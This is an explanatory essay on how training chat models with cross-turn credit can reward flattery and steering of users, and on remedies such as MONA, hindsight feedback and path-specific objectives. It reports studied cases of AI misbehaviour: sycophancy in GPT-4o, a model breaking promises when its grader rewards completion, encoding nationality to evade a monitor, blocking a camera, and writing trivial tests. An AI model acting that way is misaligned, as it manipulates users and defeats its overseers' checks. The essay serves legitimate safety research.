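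The dispute began with a complaint that myopic training wastes information. When an agent sends an email, a rater who has to score it immediately must guess how the recipient will react. Ordinary reinforcement learning can wait for the answer, then reward or penalise the agent, and the algorithm passes the credit back to the email. Defenders of myopic training replied that a rater can also wait for the answer before scoring the email. Critics objected that this restores the incentive that myopia should remove. If a series of actions leads the rater to believe that things have turned out very well, the rater will approve of every action in the series, and so assign credit across steps just as the algorithm would have done.

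In the business plan example, a rater who scores the first replies immediately gives the flattering one 0.5 and the candid one 0.6. Suppose the rater instead reads the whole conversation, sees a cheerful user thanking the assistant, and raises the flattering reply to 0.65. Training now rewards the flattering reply more, even with a discount factor of zero.

The two sides were using "myopic" in different senses. In the stricter sense, an action's score must not depend on its actual consequences. In the looser sense, the learning algorithm must not pass later rewards back to earlier actions, but the rater may know what happened later when scoring them. Per-reply training is myopic in the looser sense, so it protects the user only when the ratings don't reflect what happened after the reply. The critics settled on the term "semi-myopia" for training in which the rater waits to see an action's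 consequences before scoring it. They accepted that it makes agents more capable than strict myopia does, but considered it easier to manipulate.

A deeper disagreement was over whether people judge actions better than they design rewards for outcomes. Defenders argued that they do. In a well-known failure, an agent in a boat-racing game went in circles because this earned more points than racing, and a person approving each move would have stopped it. Critics answered that a person watching just as closely could have corrected the scoring. They also expected that, once an agent was capable enough to find new strategies, people would approve its actions by predicting and judging the results, and would make the same mistakes they make when rewarding outcomes.

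Defenders doubted this, because people often judge by rules and habits without adding up consequences. Before calculating anything, most people reject killing one patient to save five others with the organs. The defenders also assumed that the rater would be more capable than the agent or have AI help, and conceded that without such a rater the critics would probably be right.

A rater who holds that an assistant shouldn't discourage a student from checking an answer will mark down a reply that does so, however pleased the student seems at the end. A rater who asks only how the conversation turned out may mark it up. But reading ahead can also help the first kind of rater, who might not notice the harm until a later turn shows that the student handed in a wrong answer. The extra turns make the rating safer if the rater can recognise harm in them, and riskier if they show only the user's satisfaction.

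### Choosing between versions

Companies train several candidate models, test them on users and release the best. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), for example, compares whole chat systems by how many users return and how long they stay. Even if each candidate learned from ratings of single replies, such a comparison reflects the combined effect of all its replies on users during the test.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed on a small scale how this can undo myopia. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it weren't there, and revealed if a change in training leads the learner to act on it. In their main test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both its current and previous moves.

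| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. A myopic agent should still defect. Cooperation corresponds to steering here because it gives up immediate reward to improve the conditions for the next one.

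Agents trained with a discount factor of zero almost never learned to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues then trained groups of these agents in parallel. At intervals, the system replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, judged by their latest reward, and randomly adjusted their learning rates. When the groups were large, the agents often cooperated. Each agent's own updates still pushed it towards defecting, but agents that tended to cooperate earned higher rewards and were less likely to be replaced.

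This happened even when selection took place after every round, so a long testing period can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent cooperating now probably also cooperated in the last round, and its current reward includes the benefit. They found the same confusion without selection in Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each move from experience. It kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, again with a discount factor of zero.

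Unlike the agent in this game, a chat model can usually see its previous move, and comparing replies to the same history removes the confusion. But the confusion may return when something outside the history carries over, such as trust a user built up in earlier sessions that the model has no record of. A warm reply might then look better than it is because warm replies tend to go to warm users.

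Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article increases interest in its topic. Selecting among recommenders by accuracy made users' interests drift faster and further. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those under selection also caused more drift than equally accurate ones without it. Weaker recommenders caused less drift under selection than without it, which suggests that a system has to be fairly good before it can benefit from changing its users.

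They tried to hide the incentive again by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the later benefits of its actions went to another learner. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. The chat equivalent would be to switch users between model versions at random. A retention test can't do this because, as Irvine and colleagues point out, measuring thirty-day retention requires keeping the same users on the same chatbot for all thirty days. That also lets a version benefit from the users it has shaped.

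Selection between versions still shapes a model's behavior only weakly. Choosing the best of eight candidates provides at most three bits of information, whereas a training run compares many thousands of replies. A few rounds of selection can preserve a steering habit that one candidate happens to have, but they are unlikely to produce an elaborate strategy that none of the candidates shows.

### The GPT-4o update

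In April 2025, GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, became sycophantic after OpenAI gave user feedback a larger role in training. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had begun to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal from users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory does so in general.

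Comparing versions before release then failed to catch the problem. OpenAI compared ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use among a small number of users, who seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive signals. It later called that decision wrong.

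The case is good evidence that user approval can push a deployed model towards flattery, both in training and in the decision to release, but it isn't evidence that replies were rewarded for ratings in later turns. OpenAI describes training as giving the model a prompt, rating its responses and making the better ones more likely. It doesn't specify whether a thumbs up applied to one reply or a whole conversation, or whether any reply got credit for later ratings. Rewarding each reply for its own rating would be enough to explain the flattery, because a user can enjoy a compliment and give a thumbs up immediately.

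In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". If users tire of flattery, measuring satisfaction over a longer period would discourage it, much as longer horizons discouraged clickbait. If flattery instead makes users attached to the assistant, the same measure would reward that attachment. A change meant to stop models from gaming single ratings could thus introduce a cross-turn incentive, depending on how OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction and whether it uses the measure in training or only to compare versions.

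### Habits from agent tasks

Developers also train chat assistants on long tasks such as programming, where the reward may come after many steps and every step gets credit for it. The same parameters produce the chat replies, so a habit learned on those tasks could appear in chat even if every chat update uses only the reward for a single reply.

One candidate is a habit of working out what the grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measures how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other reversed the two preferences. They then gave both copies a programming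 task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 programming evaluations, late versions were also more likely than early ones to follow the grader's supposed coding style preferences over those of users or developers.

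For this to become steering, the habit has to carry over to chat, and the model has to start changing its grader's preferences instead of following them. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the habit might not carry over, because a model might rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. Their tests offer no direct evidence on whether a model would start changing preferences, since the graders' preferences were fixed. A model that treats the user as its grader might just tell them what they want to hear.

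Work on why traits spread in training gives some reason to expect the first step. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe natural selection. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's average = covariance(w, z) / average of w,

where z is 1 for replies that show the trait and 0 for the rest, and w is the factor by which training multiplies a reply's probability before rescaling. Suppose 20% of replies involve guessing what the grader wants, and training multiplies their probability by 1.2 while leaving the others at 1. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032 and the average of w is 1.04, so one update raises the trait's share by about 3 points, to 23%. After ten such updates it would be about 61%. The trait only has to go along with higher reward; nobody has to reward it. In a toy experiment, traits rose or fell as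 the equation predicts, and a trait that no reply showed could not spread at all.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Using a simple mathematical model, *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A habit of asking what the grader wants can help in every task, while a programming trick helps only in programming. If the hypothesis is right, adding chat to a mixture of agent tasks would strengthen the general habit and make it more likely to appear in chat.

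The evidence that reinforcement learning produces this habit is mixed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment of Højmark and colleagues on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. The o3 result may therefore depend on the length or content of that training run, but outsiders can't check this because OpenAI has not released the intermediate versions.

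## How can training improve long conversations without rewarding steering?

Safety training, judge filters and evolving penalties leave the incentive to steer in place and are meant to catch the bad replies that result. Developers can also change the incentive itself. They can have an overseer judge how a reply will affect later turns, show the rater more information, choose a different rater, count fewer turns toward the reward, or stop rewarding the model for some of its effects on the user.

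The example of the student with the probability exercise shows why this is hard. Explaining the method and how to check it was rated 5 and then 2. Discouraging the student from checking was rated 4 and then 5, and so was asking which course the exercise came from. Because the harmful advice and the helpful question received the same ratings, any remedy that separates them needs other information.

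### An overseer who predicts the effects

MONA, the Google DeepMind method for short-sighted training, gets that information from an overseer. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. For each reply y after history h, training maximises

r_I(h, y) + r_A(h, y),

where r_I is the immediate rating and r_A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the reply improves the prospects for the rest of the conversation. Ratings of later replies don't count. The overseer may think far ahead, consult other people or ask the model to explain itself, but must not use what actually happened after the reply.

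Suppose the student's overseer adds 2 points to the question because it should lead to a better-pitched answer, deducts 1 from the reply that discourages checking, and leaves the explanation's score unchanged. The question then gets 6, the explanation 5 and the discouraging reply 3. The model learns to ask first, even though the student's second rating never counts towards the first reply.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods received the same reward at each step, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

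In the first environment, a Gemini model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated the tests for correctness but not for coverage. Ordinary training taught the model to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The ordinarily trained model earned more reward in training than the MONA model but did worse on hidden tests.

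The second was the loan task described earlier. Apart from nationality, the best predictor of the right decision was the applicant's finances, which gave the right answer only 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with MONA came close to 0.4. The model trained the ordinary way exceeded it by hinting at nationality through the tone of the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but its penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale up to 1.

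The third, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then score twice. Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that, in the data released with MONA, agents cheated in 91.5% of episodes with ordinary training and in none with MONA. Agents trained with MONA did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. When Farquhar and colleagues started from an agent that always cheated, MONA also trained it to stop, so the method does more than keep agents from discovering bad strategies.

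The approval in that comparison came from a policy that already did the task perfectly. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced that policy with two small classifiers that estimated how likely each action was to be part of intended or cheating behaviour. The best resulting agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so the lack of cheating is weak evidence of safety. The low success rate does suggest that building a good overseer may be the difficult part.

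Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Heath tested MONA in conversation. The closest experiment is the single-reply baseline in Education Dialogue that trained on Gemini's predictions, but it did not measure steering. A developer could try MONA in chat by changing the raters' instructions without changing the training algorithm. Raters would judge how a reply is likely to help over the rest of the conversation before anyone had seen the rest. They could still approve a reply because it sounds as if it will help later, even if it won't.

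MONA's protection against steering depends on what the overseer predicts. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the later reward that the best possible policy would earn, MONA also finds the best policy for total reward. They offer this as evidence that short-sighted training need not limit a model. But when the reward is a user's ratings, the same result means that an overseer who forecast those ratings perfectly would reward steering again. An overseer who foresaw the student's second rating and added it would give 7 to the explanation and 9 to both the question and the discouragement. The overseer has to judge whether the student will be better off, rather than whether the student will be pleased.

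Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce the approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. In a conversation, they would look like this.

| What the overseer does | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the conversation themselves after this reply | Very safe, but the model learns only moves that the overseer could follow up |
| Predicts how useful the reply will be if the model carries on, without watching it do so | Allows more strategies, as long as the overseer can see why they help |
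| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Allows cleverer strategies, but the predictor may count a successful trick as success |
| Finishes the conversation themselves in a simulation and scores the result | A reply can nudge the overseer into completing a trick without noticing |
| Has the model finish it in a simulation and scores the result | Close to ordinary reinforcement learning, except for tricks that the simulator can't reproduce |
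| Waits for the real outcome | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second approach to often be the right one. CollabLLM's simulated look-ahead, which produced some of the best evidence for cross-turn credit, resembles the fifth approach.

### A rater who sees the consequences

A reply can mislead a rater who has to predict its consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore show raters simulated consequences before asking for a rating, a method they call hindsight feedback.

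In the main experimental setting, a chatbot advises a shopper choosing among three products. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the shopper has to ask. Suppose the shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. A chatbot that claims that one does may get a good rating at the end of the chat. Under hindsight feedback, a language model playing the shopper first decides whether to buy, then learns whether the purchase meets the requirement, and only then says which of two chatbots served it better.

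Liang and colleagues measured the shopper's actual benefit with a separate score. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable product was $800 scores 0.8. They then had 200 people shop with a chatbot trained on either immediate or hindsight feedback.

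| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Ratings from the end of the chat were almost the same for the two chatbots, so a company relying on them alone would have missed the benefit of hindsight training. The benefit also extended beyond shopping. On TrustLLM, a benchmark of trustworthiness, the average score for avoiding fabrication rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after hindsight training and fell to 0.43 after training on immediate feedback.

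Liang and colleagues explain the improvement by comparing two averages. A rater who must predict the future averages over their beliefs after the conversation, which the chatbot helped to form. A rater with hindsight instead sees an outcome drawn from a simulator. If the simulator doesn't take the chatbot's claims as evidence about the television, lying about its resolution can't improve the outcome.

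But the shopper's decision is part of that outcome, and the chatbot influences the decision. Hindsight feedback therefore rewards whatever leads people to choices they later approve of. A chatbot could do that by telling the truth about the products, or by convincing the shopper that 8K was never worth having, so that they are happy with a cheaper set. Liang and colleagues assigned each participant a requirement, so their experiment could not show whether a chatbot would learn to change that requirement. Bob, who approves of his own conversion to conspiracy theories, would also give a high rating in hindsight.

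Farquhar and colleagues object on similar grounds. They accept that hindsight feedback addresses sycophancy within a single reply, but argue that it allows models to learn strategies spread over several steps. They cite the loan experiment, in which the model learned to hint at nationality once its approval came from a frozen model's decisions. They think foresight, combined with other defences against single-reply tricks, will be safer for future superhuman systems.

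For today's assistants, whether to include outcomes in the rating depends largely on whether developers can set the standard of success before the conversation starts. Whether a product meets a stated requirement or a program passes its tests doesn't depend on the user's mood, so including those outcomes mostly rewards better help. In companionship or political discussion, the standard is the user's own view, which the assistant can change. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages.

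### Ratings from someone other than the user

The student's case showed that having an expert outside the conversation do the rating can remove the reward for discouraging checks. But Liang and colleagues note that a separate evaluator's beliefs also depend on what the assistant wrote. The 8K claim would fool an annotator without access to the product list as easily as it fooled the shopper.

Adding an outside judge at every turn also does little if training still passes later rewards back to earlier turns. The monitor in the loan task was such a judge, and the model learned to get past it under ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with weak antibiotics, which selects for resistant bacteria. Likewise, a judge who penalises open flattery could leave behind the kinds of steering the judge can't recognise.

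Outside raters also miss things only the user knows, such as whether an explanation made sense to a student or a suggested flight suits a traveller. A developer could ask users for facts, such as whether the code ran or the ticket arrived, and ask an expert to judge the advice. The assistant would then gain less from influencing the user's mood, provided the expert doesn't see how pleased the user was.

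### Counting fewer turns

Developers can also give later ratings less weight by lowering the discount factor γ, or ignore ratings beyond a fixed number of turns. In the student's case, the question and the discouragement each score 4 + 5γ, while the explanation scores 5 + 2γ. Both score higher than the explanation when γ is above one third and lower when it is below, so no discount factor favors the question over the explanation without also favoring the discouragement.

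A fixed cut-off worked better in Camera Dropbox because cheating took more steps than doing the task. Farquhar and colleagues could choose a horizon long enough for the agent to deliver the box but too short for it to benefit from blocking the camera. When they changed the grid so that blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons became safe. When they made the overseer's approval noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but some horizons still gave strong performance without cheating. An overseer with good foresight therefore allows a shorter horizon, because the agent has less need to plan for itself.

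Chat may not offer such a gap. Flattery is rewarded on the next turn, as in the business plan example, while teaching a complex concept, an example from Carroll and colleagues, takes several turns. A two-turn cut-off could therefore discourage teaching and still reward flattery.

### Giving no credit for changing the user

The remedies so far limit how far credit travels, while Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, limit the routes it can take. They call part of an environment delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate action can easily harm it, as with a person's political beliefs. The agent may affect a delicate part but receives no credit for doing so.

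To achieve this, the developer chooses a default action and scores each candidate action a by

the expected total reward after a, if the delicate part had developed as it would have after the default action.

If the student's habit of checking is treated as the delicate part and a plain explanation as the default reply, the objective scores every reply as though the student keeps checking. Discouraging checks then scores 4 + 2 = 6, because the student still finds the error in this calculation. Explaining the method scores 5 + 2 = 7. Asking the question still scores 4 + 5 = 9, because it helps by telling the model which course the student is taking. The objective separates discouraging checks from asking the question, which the ratings alone could not do.

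Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the idea with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person, while an agent with a path-specific objective that treats the person's position as the delicate part takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the second agent takes the short path, because it can respond to a change in the delicate part but has no reason to cause one.

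They also reused the simulated news recommender of Krueger and colleagues, treating users' interests as delicate but allowing an incentive to influence their loyalty. Interests drifted more slowly, accuracy stayed about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. But even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if unintended influence rarely does harm, a condition that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call stability. It would fail, for example, for a lonely user who grows dependent on an assistant that is merely pleasant.

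Using such an objective in chat would be difficult. A developer can't give a real person a reply while blocking its effect on their mood, so they need a simulator or strong assumptions. They could reset a simulated user's mood between turns, but the user's next message would mix mood with information that the assistant should use. Someone also has to decide what counts as delicate. If the habit of checking does, the model gets no credit for either teaching or discouraging it.

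### Objectives that limit influence

Carroll and colleagues examine three more objectives meant for users who change. The first, natural-shifts reward, is close to a path-specific objective. It rates each turn with the judgement the user would have had by then if the system had done nothing:

the sum over turns of r(h_t, y_t; θ), averaged over the states θ the user might be in at turn t under inaction.

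Bob would never become a conspiracy theorist if left alone, so under the natural-shifts reward, converting him earns only bad ratings. *Initial reward* would protect him too, but the natural-shifts version also lets his views develop on their own. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) takes a related approach with recommenders, estimating how a system would shift users' preferences and penalising departures from the shifts that the researchers define as safe. Penalised systems stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts than unpenalised ones.

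The second objective, constrained real-time reward, is stricter. It adds up the ratings the user gives along the way, but allows only policies under which the user's state develops exactly as it would if the system did nothing. In chat this would rule out nearly everything useful, because the user's state includes beliefs and most good answers change a belief.

The third, ParetoUD, permits influence when every version of the user would welcome it. A policy is unambiguously desirable (the UD in the name) if, for every state θ that the user could reach,

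total reward of the policy, judged by θ ≥ total reward of inaction, judged by θ.

Under ParetoUD, a policy that passes is acceptable only if no other passing policy is better for one version of the user without being worse for another. Inaction always passes, so there is always at least one policy to choose from. Carroll and colleagues worked out which policies are best under each objective in their examples.

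| Example | Natural shifts | Constrained real-time | ParetoUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, who could become a conspiracy theorist | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Derek, who wants to be a poet but would dislike it | Encourage poetry | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| A reader who would tire of clickbait | Show clickbait | Show ordinary news | Show ordinary news |
| Diana, who is tired now but later glad of a nudge to exercise | Don't nudge | Don't nudge | Don't nudge |

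Natural-shifts reward scores each turn by the preferences the user would have had without the system, and it fails in two cases. Without the system, Derek would have stayed ambitious, so every turn is scored by the preferences of an ambitious Derek, including the turns on which the real Derek is miserable. The clickbait reader would have seen only ordinary news, so the turns are scored by the preferences of someone who hasn't yet learned to distrust the headlines.

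The other two avoid both mistakes by keeping to the default of inaction, which in the clickbait example means showing ordinary news. ParetoUD does intervene in a fifth, more contrived example, but Carroll and colleagues expect inaction to be the only policy that passes in many settings. Diana's tired self can veto the nudge on its own. Similarly, a user who believes a false health claim and would rather hear nothing than a correction could veto one they would later be grateful for. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. This is reasonable advice for a product designed to change people's minds, but too strict for a general assistant, which has to answer users' questions.

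### Clarifying questions, teaching and repair

How much developers lose by giving up credit across turns depends on the kind of reply.

Clarifying questions are the easiest useful behavior to keep. Their benefit usually appears within a turn or two, so an overseer can foresee and reward it, and a path-specific objective can still credit the question for it. Training on actual later ratings still has an advantage when a question's value depends on task details the overseer doesn't know.

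Teaching is harder, because its purpose is to change the user. Objectives that ignore or forbid influence lose its benefits along with its risks, and ParetoUD lets an impatient student block the lesson. An experienced teacher acting as overseer can do better. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval equals the later reward that would follow if an expert took over, the trained model earns at least as much total reward as the expert. A model trained on a good tutor's judgement could therefore in principle match the tutor. This again assumes that the reward measures learning, since a model trained on the judgement of an expert at pleasing students would learn to please them instead.

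Repair means admitting and correcting an earlier mistake. Suppose an assistant realises that code it has already written will delete some of the user's files. Admitting this might get a rating of 2, and staying silent a 5. If the files disappear after the conversation ends, no later rating will reflect the loss, so even giving each reply full credit for later ratings would reward silence. An overseer who knows the code is faulty would reward the admission. A rater who sees a simulated outcome would too, without having to find the fault. For repairs, showing raters simulated outcomes may be worth the risk.

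No published experiment measures these costs side by side in conversation. In general, an agent trained with MONA misses strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's move 37 against Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder until the game was over. Ordinary chat probably has few such moves, since a good tutor or adviser can usually explain why an early question or hint will help.

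Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think developers can still find and patch reward hacking. They make an exception when developers can't tolerate even rare, disguised failures and don't trust their monitors to catch them. Companion and therapy chatbots may already be such a case, since standard tests missed targeted manipulation in simulations by Williams and colleagues.
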